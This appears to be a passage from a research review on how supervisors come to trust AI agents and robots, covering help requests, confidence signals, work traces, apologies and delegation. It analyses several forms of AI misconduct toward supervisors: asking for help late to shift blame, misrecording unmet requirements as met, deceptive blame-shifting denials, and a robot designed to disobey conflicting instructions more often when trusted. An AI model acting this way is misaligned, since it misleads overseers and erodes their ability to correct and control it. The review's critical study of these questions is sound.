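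q(k) = r·f·(1 − f)ᵏ / (1 − r + r·(1 − f)ᵏ)

where r is the chance that the records contain the answer and f is the chance that one search finds it if they do. With invented values of 0.6 for r and 0.5 for f, the first search succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the second 21 per cent and the third 14 per cent.

An agent with other work to do can do better by asking early, because the person can answer while the agent works. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. But a question the agent could have answered from the records may delay one that only the person can answer, so the best order depends on everything in the queue. Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cut total costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model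 assumes that people always answer correctly and leaves out any effect of the questions on trust.

The supervisor's effort also depends on the kind of help the agent asks for. *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) describes a robot that can ask a person to pick from a set of options, take partial control or steer it completely. The robot weighs how much each kind of input would reduce its uncertainty against the effort it would take from the person.

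### Requests that should not win trust

An agent that asks for help with everything rarely fails, but its supervisor never finds out what it can do. In the two-task model, a request about an easy item lowers trust from 7 to 6.7, and many such requests in a row would lower it towards 3.25. The supervisor would then trust the agent too little, because it succeeds with almost every easy item.

Asking gives no protection when the agent does not know that it is about to fail. The grocery robots had an advantage because the researchers set their success rates and built those rates into the planner. With the points used in the larger study, an uninterrupted attempt scores higher on average than a request only if the chance of success is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A robot that succeeded 70 per cent of the time but assumed 75 per cent would try when it should ask. Under the two-task policy,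 it would make this mistake mostly while the supervisor was busy. Its earlier requests could make matters worse, because a supervisor who is used to them may assume that all is well when the robot does not ask.

An agent may also ask for help to shift blame. In the invented example, a failure loses 20 minutes and a request takes 4. Suppose the agent has a 70 per cent chance of success, but hands over so late that the supervisor has only a 60 per cent chance. Trying would lose 6 minutes on average, and asking would lose 4 + 0.4 × 20 = 12. If the agent's designers count only the failures that happen under its own control, asking appears to lose only 4 minutes, so the agent will ask, and its record will show careful requests and few failures. Counting failures after a handover removes this incentive, because asking then saves time only if the supervisor's chance of success is at least 20 percentage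 points higher than the agent's. Mangalindan and colleagues assumed that the person always succeeds after taking the joystick, so their experiments cannot show whether a request came too late to be useful.

### Whether language-model agents ask at the right moments

Many software agents now run on large language models, which produce text and computer code. They can ask a question in plain words, but they have to notice that they need to. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory instructions, most of which came to light only as the agent worked. A simulated colleague supplied the missing information when a question was aimed at a gap, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. The test scores the questions by

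Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. An agent that resolves four out of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a precision of 8 per cent and scores only 14.5 per cent.

In April 2026, leading models solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide what to ask. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with a reward for well-aimed questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

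Newer models have closed much of the gap. In early December 2026, the ranking in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.33 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in April at 24 per cent, has 38.33 on the same list, so the April and December figures are not directly comparable. Within the December list, Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as Opus 4.6.

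The need to ask is unusually obvious in these tasks, because the instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when stuck, and guessing almost never works. Agents ask less often in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where they operate a computer for simulated users who leave some wishes unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent. No other model asked in more than 5 per cent. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 24 per cent were about something the user had left out, and 53 per cent were about something the user had already said. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, the agents worded their questions nearly faultlessly but often failed to recognise that they needed to ask one.

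An agent can also ask too late for the answer to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld part of an agent's instructions and supplied it at a set point in the work. On short tasks using software tools, agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40 per cent of the time. This rose to 78 per cent when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only to 50 per cent at three-tenths, and by seven-tenths the benefit had gone. Answers stayed useful for much longer in code repair, where agents that learned the goal nine-tenths of the way through still succeeded 71 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for those that never learned it. When three models from late 2025 could choose whether and when to ask in a set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked, while GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions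 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, on average about halfway through.

Supervisors may not notice when an agent should have asked for help, because guesses sometimes turn out right. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tested whether four models could choose the right item on a website when the request was ambiguous. Reviewers traced 78 runs that ended with the right item. In 69 of them, the agent chose while the request still had at least two possible readings. The agent had received an answer that settled which reading was meant in only three of the 78. A supervisor who saw only the results would have thought the agents understood the request.

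## What an agent tells its supervisor: confidence, explanations and apologies

A supervisor needs more from an agent than the result to tell sound work from a lucky guess. A trust signal is information an agent gives about its ability, its reasons or its failures, such as a confidence figure, a record of past jobs or an apology. Actions can also be signals, as when Xu's robots slow down or Chen and colleagues' simulated arm drops a bottle on purpose. Many agents can also use words, numbers and pictures.

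An agent's signals help its supervisor tell good work from bad only if they differ between the two. Suppose a scout robot's verdicts are right five times in six. If it reports 83 per cent confidence every time, the figure is accurate but doesn't show the supervisor which verdicts to check. If it reports 95 per cent for two verdicts in three and 60 per cent for the rest, and is right at those rates, the supervisor can act on the confident verdicts and check the others. A friendly manner with every verdict may also raise trust, but it raises trust in wrong verdicts as much as in right ones, so it doesn't make the agent easier to supervise.

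### Confidence and sensor reports

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports an early experiment on such signals, using a simulated scout robot. It analysed data from 202 people recruited online, who each carried out three missions to search eight buildings. As in the scouting task that Guo, Shi and Yang later simulated, the person received the robot's assessment of each building and decided whether to put on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal and restarted the mission, but the gear took about 30 seconds to put on and about as long to take off.

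The robot chose its verdicts with a POMDP, and the software turned parts of that model into sentences. It expressed the robot's belief that a building was safe as a statement of confidence, and the robot's observations as sensor reports. One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen. About one in six of the second version's verdicts was wrong, always because it called a dangerous building safe.

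The table shows the results for the faulty robot. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly one verdict in six was wrong.

| What the robot reported | Trust (1 to 7) | Missions completed | Correct decisions | Right verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 4.31 | 52% | 72% | 78% | 57% |
| Verdict, camera and chemical sensor | 4.28 | 43% | 74% | 81% | 59% |
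| Verdict, camera, chemical sensor and microphone | 6.07 | 94% | 87% | 91% | 34% |
| Verdict and confidence | 6.15 | 97% | 92% | 96% | 28% |

Reports from two sensors made no significant difference to trust or performance, although people felt they understood the robot better. When the camera detected no gunmen, the report read the same whether the building was empty or the camera had missed someone. The microphone could add evidence by picking up a suspicious conversation in a building that looked empty. The confidence figure gave similar evidence, because it fell when the readings conflicted.

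With either of these two signals, people followed more of the right verdicts and fewer of the wrong ones. This change does not show up in the overall rate at which people followed the robot, which rose from 74 per cent with the verdict alone to 85 per cent with the confidence figure. That rise was not significant, but the rise in correct decisions was. With the robot that was always right, none of the explanations made a significant difference.

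A confidence figure also lets supervisors take the stakes into account. If putting on gear takes one minute and a fatal mistake loses ten minutes (an invented figure), going without gear saves time on average only when the chance of danger is below one in ten. A supervisor should then wear gear even if the robot is 78 per cent confident that the building is safe.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers added the confidence figure and the microphone report in a second round of recruitment, after the two-sensor report had failed, so the people who saw them may have differed from those who saw only verdicts. All 18 people excluded for incomplete data had been in groups that received explanations, so those who remained in these groups may have been more diligent.

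A companion paper, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, reports the same averages for three of the four groups, so it does not confirm the result independently. People given a confidence figure trusted the faulty robot about as much as the perfect one (6.15 against 6.18). Wang, Pynadath and Hill suggest that the figure raised trust by making the robot more useful. The ratings are reasonable if people were judging the robot as a source of information, since those given the figure completed nearly all their missions, but too high if they were rating the robot's own judgement.

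People who received only the confidence figure also reported that they understood how the robot made decisions. The figure contained no information about this, so they could not have known that the camera needed repair. Across the groups in the companion paper, trust correlated more strongly with this feeling of understanding (0.71) than with correct decisions (0.51).

### Records of past success

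A robot can state its confidence only if it has a reasonable estimate of its own chance of being right. Another option is to show the supervisor how the agent has done on similar work. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes building such records from Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes in which people compared two language models' answers to the same request. Software sorts the requests into 30 types by meaning, and then calculates two figures:

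win rate of a model on a task type = comparisons it won / comparisons it took part in

tie rate of a task type = comparisons that ended in a tie / all comparisons

When a new request arrives, the system names the task type and lets the user correct it. It gives the job to the model with the highest win rate for that type and shows the user why. If the tie rate is above a set threshold, the system adds a safeguard, such as a clarifying question or a check by the runner-up. It also keeps a log so that people can trace errors.

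The idea addresses a real gap, because an overall ranking doesn't show that a model may be good at one kind of work and poor at another. But these records contain little information about such differences. Gu tested whether knowing the task type helped predict the outcome of a vote, given which models were competing and how their answers differed. Accuracy rose from 54.1 to 54.8 per cent. On a separate ten-point scale of how difficult a request was, knowing the type reduced the typical error only from about 1.60 points to 1.57.

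Win rates also don't measure reliability, because they depend on the opponents and on what voters like, and a tie counts as a failure to win. If two models both answer every simple arithmetic question correctly and voters call every comparison a tie, both have a win rate of zero, and the high tie rate triggers extra checks on work that doesn't need them. Voters judge single answers in a chat, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps. A record of completed jobs and the share that were correct would be closer to what a supervisor needs. Nobody has yet tested Gu's cues on users, so their effect on trust and reliance is unknown.

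### Traces of finished work

Many software agents leave a trace, a record of their plan, actions and reasons, often with screenshots. In principle, a supervisor can use it to find the step where something went wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and asks for approval before actions it cannot undo.

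In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once, using the ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

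The second study compared a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a specification, which was a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be right, plus a list of the agent's assumptions. People recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to differences in task difficulty. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can follow one and still read the wrong price.

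Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface that linked the checklist and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
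| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the two extra correct judgements were both about right answers. So the new interface helped people find errors faster, but it did not help them find more.

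The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than those who accepted a right one, which could have prompted them to check again. With the new interface, this difference disappeared. People missed only 11 errors in each condition, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the interface's design is a plausible cause. The researchers wrote its checklist by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the interface put a green tick next to that requirement, which made the mistake look like a success.

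The experiment may understate the value of a better trace, because participants could use the browser and many redid the task, which several said they would not do in everyday use. Participants especially liked the list of assumptions, and one had praised the earlier specification for showing what the agent could not find. Such entries show supervisors where the answer could be wrong. A tick beside an item is useful only if something other than the agent's own account has confirmed that item.

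### A more attentive robot

An agent's manner while it works can also affect trust. In the pilot study *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration*, people solved a mystery with a small talking robot. They first identified a suspect by asking the robot yes-or-no questions, then worked out a location from computer logs, with the robot's help if they wanted it. A neutral version of the robot answered questions and gave basic guidance, while a responsive version also offered encouragement, acknowledged frustration and volunteered help when the person seemed stuck.

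Twenty-nine people took part, but the main analysis left out five whose speech the robot could hardly understand. On a questionnaire about the experience of working together, the other 24 gave average trust scores of 67 out of 100 for the responsive robot and 39 for the neutral one. On a second questionnaire, about the robot's performance, the averages were 77 and 59. The difference in overall accuracy, 66 per cent against 60, was not significant.

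The researchers conclude that trust depended more on the quality of the interaction than on success in the task. But the responsive robot was also more helpful. Coders who read the transcripts found helpful guidance in 84 per cent of its exchanges, compared with 68 per cent of the neutral robot's. They found reasoning about the problem in 37 per cent and 12 per cent, respectively. Nine of the 14 people who worked with the responsive robot identified the suspect, compared with three of the ten who worked with the neutral one. This difference was not significant either, but with so few people, only a very large difference would have been.

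Trust may therefore have risen because the robot seemed more attentive, because it gave better help, or both. Separating these causes would have required a robot that gave the same extra guidance without the encouragement and sympathy. The effect is also uncertain, because with all 29 people included, the estimated gain shrank to about seven points on each questionnaire and both ranges of plausible values included zero. Leaving out the failed conversations could have exaggerated the effect if the robot's manner influenced which conversations failed.

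### Apologies, promises, explanations and denials

After a failure, an agent can try to repair trust with words. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* compared four kinds of message in a simulated hospital. The researchers analysed data from 16 online participants, after excluding three who had not taken the task seriously. In each of 60 rounds, the participant either sent a robot to deliver medicine or steered it by remote control, and then did a counting task. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time, whether a delivery went to one room or several.

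After each failure, the robot gave one of these messages:

- a short explanation, such as that it had mixed up the room numbers
- a long explanation, which gave a cause and a remedy, such as that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and that staff had cleaned the lens
- an apology with a promise that the mistake would not happen again
- a denial, which blamed wrong room information or the absence of anyone to receive the delivery

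The researchers fitted a model with two levels of trust, high and low, as in the larger grocery study. When trust was high, people sent the robot on all single-room deliveries and 91 per cent of the others. When it was low, they sent it about half the time. The table shows how often trust changed.

| Event | Low trust becomes high | High trust becomes low |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 21% | 0% |
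| Failure with short explanation | 0% | 17% |
| Failure with long explanation | 10% | 26% |
| Failure with apology and promise | 4% | 33% |
| Failure with denial | 0% | 12% |

The best message therefore depended on how much the person already trusted the robot. Denial was the best at preserving high trust, and the apology with a promise was the worst. Denial did nothing for people whose trust was low. The long explanation was the message most likely to restore their trust, though a successful delivery was twice as effective.

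These differences are tentative. Even if people had sent the robot every time, 960 rounds would have produced only about 60 failures per message, and the model divides those by level of trust. Every failure also came with a message, so the experiment cannot show whether any message worked better than none.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* also leaves unclear how much trust would have recovered without an apology. The study tested a four-legged robot with 30 people at one university. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. After a failed delivery, average trust then rose from 57.0 to 65.6 out of 100, regaining 44 per cent of what the failure had lost. After the robot miscounted bricks, trust regained 38 per cent of the loss. Some of this recovery might have happened anyway, since people often soften a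 judgement after a few moments.

The researchers also asked about separate aspects of trust. After the failed delivery, ratings of the robot's warmth recovered to the high 70s, above their starting level, but ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. People apparently liked the apologetic robot but remembered that it had failed. After one failure, 90 per cent said they would give it another chance at a similar task, compared with 63 per cent after two.

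The apology affected people differently. The recovered trust faded quickly among those aged 18 to 24 but lasted among those aged 25 to 30. In the delivery task, the five people with the most negative attitudes to robots trusted the robot even less after the apology. Some of them said they would rather have immediate action than an apology on a noisy building site with deadlines. These groups are so small that the patterns are only suggestions for further study.

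### Restoring trust without improving the agent

Both experiments are open to the objection that the robot regained trust without getting any better. In the building-site study, people rated their trust after the apology but before seeing the robot do anything else. In the hospital study, the success rate stayed at 75 per cent whatever the robot had promised or explained. Each round also introduced a robot with a new name, so nobody could find out whether a robot had kept its promise or whether cleaning the lens had helped.

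In the hospital experiment, a message that kept trust high also kept people choosing the option that earned fewer points. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and a delivery by remote control earned 30. With a 75 per cent success rate, sending the robot on its own earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, less than half as much as steering it by remote control. The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87 per cent to be the better choice. Some people may have thought the time they saved was worth the lost points.

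The researchers advise against denials that are false or that shift blame from a robot that is at fault. But a true denial gives the supervisor useful information, because a failure caused by, for example, someone entering the wrong room number is no reason to stop using the robot. The same denial could be honest after one failure and deceptive after another, so the resulting level of trust does not show whether the denial was honest.

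Defenders of trust signals can reply that a signal is useful when it changes reliance in the right cases. Suppose that after a failure, half of the robots have a fault that staff have fixed, and will now succeed 95 per cent of the time. The other half still have the fault and will succeed 60 per cent of the time (the numbers are invented). With the hospital experiment's points, a repaired robot earns 42.5 on average and an unrepaired one loses 10. The supervisor's average then depends on what the robots report:

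| What the supervisor learns | What the supervisor does | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Steers every delivery | 30 |
| A true report of which robots staff have repaired | Sends those and steers the rest | 36.25 |
| The same reassurance from every robot, and believes it | Sends them all | 16.25 |

The true report and the blanket reassurance might both restore the supervisor's trust in the repaired robots, but only the true report leaves the supervisor wary of the others.

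Trust ratings alone cannot show this difference. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends judging explanations by a trust questionnaire together with a measure of behaviour, such as reliance. But a measure of reliance has to count the occasions when the agent was right separately from those when it was wrong.

Two of these studies measured whether people accepted good guidance and rejected bad. The scout-robot experiment recorded whether people made the correct decision at each building, and informative signals improved their decisions when the robot was faulty. The trace study recorded whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, and they caught no more errors with the new interface than with the old one. The hospital experiment measured reliance, but its messages gave people no way to predict which delivery would fail next. The building-site study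 measured only whether people would give the robot another chance, and the mystery study did not measure how well people judged the guidance. An experiment on trust repair could test this by having some robots improve after a failure while others stay the same. One group of supervisors would get truthful messages, and another would get the same apology from every robot. Researchers would then record which robots the supervisors send out again.

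## Which work supervisors hand over, and to which agent

Supervisors delegate when they hand a task, or a kind of action, to an agent, for example by choosing which robot to send on a job. Most of the experiments so far measured reliance on an agent that already had the job. Delegation comes earlier and involves a comparison, because supervisors could also do the work themselves or give it to another agent.

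A supervisor needs more than one overall trust score per agent to decide which agent should get a job. Suppose two drones each succeed at 75 per cent of their jobs. The first succeeds at 95 per cent of photography jobs and 55 per cent of firefighting jobs, and the second has the opposite record. A supervisor who looks only at the overall records would trust the drones equally and have no basis for choosing between them. Knowing what each drone is good at, the supervisor could give photography to the first and firefighting to the second, and 95 per cent of the jobs would succeed.

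### What carries over to a new task

*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) examines how people decide whether to hand over a task they have never seen the agent do. In the study, 400 people recruited online played a game with a simulated drone. In the first task, the drone photographed targets at one of two places, which differed in weather and number of targets. Participants could let the drone choose the place or give up some points to choose it themselves. They then saw the result and rated the drone's skill, its tolerance for risk and their overall trust in it, each from 0 to 100.

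Two new tasks followed the five rounds, with no results shown. Mapping required the same skill, taking photographs in various kinds of weather, but now offered a choice between wide coverage and accuracy. Firefighting required a new skill but again offered a safer and a riskier choice.

The drone had four versions, each either skilled or unskilled and either cautious or risk-seeking. The skilled versions always succeeded in clear weather and succeeded 66 per cent of the time in thunderstorms. The unskilled versions succeeded 66 per cent of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms.

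The main analysis covers the 200 people who knew that their partner was a robot. They could tell the skilled drones from the unskilled ones, rating their ability at 52 and 29 on average. Their beliefs about skill and risk-taking carried over differently to new tasks. Skill ratings shifted less between searching and mapping (14 points on average) than between searching and firefighting (17 points). Risk-taking ratings shifted more for mapping (22 points) than for firefighting (16 points). Both differences are small but statistically significant. Overall trust shifted by similar amounts for both new tasks, so a single trust rating would not have shown this pattern.

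Xie and colleagues also fitted a formula to people's decisions to hand over control. The table shows the probabilities it implies for a typical participant who rates the drone's skill at 50.

| Participant's own preference | Drone seems cautious (risk rating 20) | Drone seems to seek risks (risk rating 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Safer option | 81% | 60% |
| Riskier option | 48% | 77% |

People were more willing to hand over control to a drone whose goals seemed to match their own, and skill had a smaller effect. For a cautious person with a cautious drone, raising the skill rating from 20 to 80 raises the probability of handing over control only from 77 to 85 per cent. The game's design probably explains part of this, because taking over changed where the drone went but not how well it did its job. Skill should matter more in tasks that people can do better by hand.

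A formula that used only overall trust fitted the decisions much worse than the full formula, by 82 points on the Akaike criterion. Some of that gap arose because it also left out which option the participant preferred. But removing only the drone's perceived intentions from the full formula worsened the fit by 84 points, and removing only its perceived skill worsened it by 39.

The other 200 participants believed another person was choosing the places, although the same software made the choices. They reported more trust than the first group but did not hand over control significantly more often.

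The experiment cannot show whether people were right to carry their beliefs over. The drones had no set success rate in mapping or firefighting, so there was no correct level of trust for those tasks.

### Learning each other's limits

A supervisor can divide work more sensibly once they know what the agent cannot do, and the agent can help by showing its limits. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, built a robot that shows its limits while learning the person's. The robot and a participant filled a shopping list of eight or nine items, taking six turns each. Only the participant knew the list, and they could not tell the robot what was on it. The robot could not pick up small sweets, and the participant could not pick up a corrosive cleaner. Some cups were faulty, and the robot was better than the participant at choosing good ones.

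Ignorance of someone's limits leads to mistakes about their goals. If a person never reaches for the cleaning agent, a robot that assumes they can pick up everything will conclude that it is not on the list. Lee and colleagues' robot therefore estimates the person's chance of success with each kind of item from a count of successes and failures. It keeps a second set of counts for what the person probably believes about the robot. Its planner is a POMDP with an added reward for making that belief accurate:

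calibration reward = min(p, q) + min(1 − p, 1 − q) = 1 − |p − q|

Here p is the chance of success the person expects of the robot, and q is the robot's real chance. If the person thinks the robot has a 70 per cent chance of picking up the sweets, but its real chance is zero, the reward is 0.3. The robot can raise the reward by hovering its hand over the sweets to show that it can't pick them up. The gesture lowers trust in the skill the robot lacks. Chen and colleagues' deliberate drops were meant to do the same, but the gesture is truthful and breaks nothing.

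Twenty-eight people took part, half with this robot and half with one that inferred the shopping list but had no model of anyone's abilities. Over the last three of five rounds, teams with the calibrating robot earned significantly more (p = 0.002). Its partners also reported more trust after the final round (p = 0.037), but the other three survey questions showed no significant difference. A standard correction for four comparisons would require p below 0.0125, so the evidence about trust is weak.

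Participants' beliefs about the robot moved closer to its real abilities. However, the researchers had excluded four people who could not pick up the bottle at all but said at the end that the robot was worse at it than they were. The researchers treated this answer as a failed consistency check, but it could also be the kind of mistaken belief the robot was supposed to correct.

### Advice that fits the supervisor's priorities

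Even a capable agent can be a poor choice if it weighs competing goals differently from its supervisor. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested an adviser that learns how its supervisor weighs those goals. Students at the University of Michigan searched 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, the adviser recommended either sending in an armoured robot first, which took about 15 seconds, or going straight in, which lost 5 points of health if a gunman was there.

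The model gives each person a weight w, between 0 and 1, for health against time:

reward = −w · (health lost) − (1 − w) · (time lost)

P(person follows the advice) = t + (1 − t) · q

Here t is trust, and q, which depends on w, is the chance that the person would have chosen the recommended action anyway. The adviser cannot see w, so it infers w from the person's choices, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a probability for each possible value of w and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every choice.

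Suppose the adviser recommends going straight in, and thinks the person is equally likely to be health-minded (q = 0.2) or in a hurry (q = 0.8). With trust at 0.6, a health-minded person refuses the advice 32 per cent of the time and a hurried person 8 per cent. A refusal raises the probability that the person is health-minded from 0.50 to 0.80, while acceptance lowers it only to about 0.43. The adviser learns less about people who trust it more. With trust at 0.95, a refusal is just as informative but happens at about one site in 40 instead of one in five, and acceptance leaves the probability at 0.49.

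The model can also treat an error as a preference. Someone who overestimates the danger and someone who cares a lot about health will make similar choices, and the model attributes both people's choices to w.

Bhat and colleagues compared three strategies, and each participant completed one mission with each. The "non-learner" assumed the person's weights were the same as its own. The "non-adaptive learner" learned the person's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still gave advice based on its own weights. The "adaptive learner" learned the person's weights and used them for both its predictions and its advice. In the first experiment, with 30 people, learning started from an estimate based on earlier participants. In the second, with 24 people, it started with all weights equally likely. The team score in the table combines the health and time remaining, weighted by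 each person's stated priorities.

| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Experiment 1: advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Experiment 1: team score | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Experiment 2: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Experiment 2: advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
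| Experiment 2: team score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

In the first experiment, adapting made no significant difference to trust, and people were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner in future than on the non-learner. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it less predictable. In the second experiment, the adaptive learner gained much more trust and people found the work less frustrating, but learning the weights without acting on them hardly helped.

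The starting estimate cannot explain the whole contrast, because the non-learner did not learn from one and still earned far less trust in the second experiment. Its fixed priorities were probably further from the participants' priorities in that experiment. If so, adapting helps when the agent's built-in priorities are a poor fit, but adds little when they already suit most of the people it works with. An earlier paper on the same three strategies, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, also found that the adaptive robot earned the most trust. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) found in simulations that shared priorities were important for trust when overall risk was high.

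It is less clear whether the adaptive learner deserved the extra trust. Participants followed its advice more often in the second experiment, but their teams did not score significantly better with it in either experiment, measured by the participants' own priorities. People easily accept advice that matches what they already want, so their acceptance does not show that the adviser judged the danger well.

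### Several robots under one supervisor

A supervisor with several robots can rarely watch any of them closely, and may be too far away for sensors to pick up their reactions. The system that Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, designed for search and rescue infers trust in each robot from the timing of messages alone. The supervisor can ask a robot what it is doing or tell it to go to a certain building. Each kind of message between a given sender and receiver has an expected rate:

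rate = λ₀ · exp(θ₁·I + θ₂·R + θ₃·C + θ₄·T)

I is how often the sender has sent this message before, and R is how often the receiver has sent messages the other way. C is 1 if the sender is human, T is trust, and λ₀ is a base rate. The software estimates the four θ values from a practice session, after which people rate their trust in each robot. During the mission, it uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of T from the messages in each time interval.

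For example, suppose a distrustful supervisor averages two questions a minute about what a robot is doing, and a trusting one averages one question every two minutes (the rates are invented). If both types of supervisor are equally likely at first, a minute with two questions raises the probability of distrust to 0.78, and a minute of silence lowers it to 0.18. Silence counts as evidence of trust, as in Xu's model, so a supervisor who is busy with another robot could look trusting.

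The trust estimate determines each robot's autonomy, which Li and Zhang define as the probability that it disobeys an instruction that conflicts with its own reasoning. A robot that the supervisor trusts more therefore disobeys such instructions more often. When trust is low, at the start or after an apparent mistake, the robot also tries to build trust, for example by explaining its decision and asking for confirmation, or by reporting the estimated probability of danger.

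Sixteen students each worked with two simulated robots to rescue earthquake victims before a gas leak caused an explosion. With the new system, teams avoided the explosion almost every time, significantly more often than when each robot's autonomy was fixed at a level based on the participant's trust rating from practice. Participants also sent fewer commands with the new system, and all 16 preferred it, although two wanted a manual override.

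Much of the benefit may come from the design of the mission. Only the robots could detect the gas, so a robot that refused an instruction to deal with the leak was usually right. Participants tended to have little trust in the robots at first, which kept autonomy low in the comparison condition. A robot that always put the leak first, or one that explained itself without estimating trust, might have done as well, but the study tested neither. Where the supervisor has better information, the same rule could make a trusted robot ignore a correct order.

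### How trust spreads between people

Supervisors who share a group of robots also hear about them from each other. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Enabling Team of Teams*, model this by letting a teammate's opinion of the robot also change the two totals in Guo and Yang's earlier formula for trust, α / (α + β):

α increases by a · c · (r − t) if r is greater than t

β increases by b · c · (t − r) if r is less than t

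Here t is the supervisor's current trust in the robot, r is the teammate's trust in the robot, and c is the supervisor's trust in the teammate. The weights a and b differ from person to person. Suppose α is 60 and β is 40, so t is 0.60, and both weights are 50. If c is 0.8 and r is 0.9, α increases by 12 and the supervisor's trust in the robot rises to 0.64. If r were only 0.2, β would instead increase by 16 and that trust would fall to 0.52.

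Fifteen pairs of people tested the model in a search task with two drones. It described their trust significantly better than a version that counted only direct experience. Part of this advantage may come from its two extra weights, since adding weights helps a model fit the data used to set them.

With such a model, an agent could estimate a supervisor's trust in it before they have worked together. But the formula for a teammate's opinion has no term for how the robot performs, so unjustified trust spreads as easily as justified trust. The formula also passes on trust as a single number for all tasks, so a colleague who has only seen a drone take photographs could raise a supervisor's trust in it for fighting fires.

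### Doing it or delegating it in software

People who use software agents can often choose at each step whether to click through an application themselves or tell the agent what they want. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) recorded these choices on a website for managing posts and user accounts. Seventy-three students completed 16 tasks that involved creating, reading, updating or deleting records. One group had only the ordinary interface, a second also had a chat assistant, and the third had both and was told to use the assistant as much as possible.

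The type of operation had no significant effect on how much people delegated, although the researchers had expected them to delegate less when an operation could destroy data. Participants sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task, about the same as for reading records, and 0.25 per update task. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in the number of messages. Some people rarely used the assistant even when instructed to.

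Dizon and colleagues suggest that a general tendency to trust machines may explain these differences, but they did not measure trust. They also consider the result on risk inconclusive, because the number of messages does not show how carefully someone used the assistant. A careful person might send a second message to check which record the assistant was about to delete, and so appear to delegate more. Participants also had little to lose, since the posts and accounts belonged to the experiment. Still, the researchers advise against assuming that users will be reluctant to delegate dangerous operations, and recommend previews and a way to undo the agent's changes.

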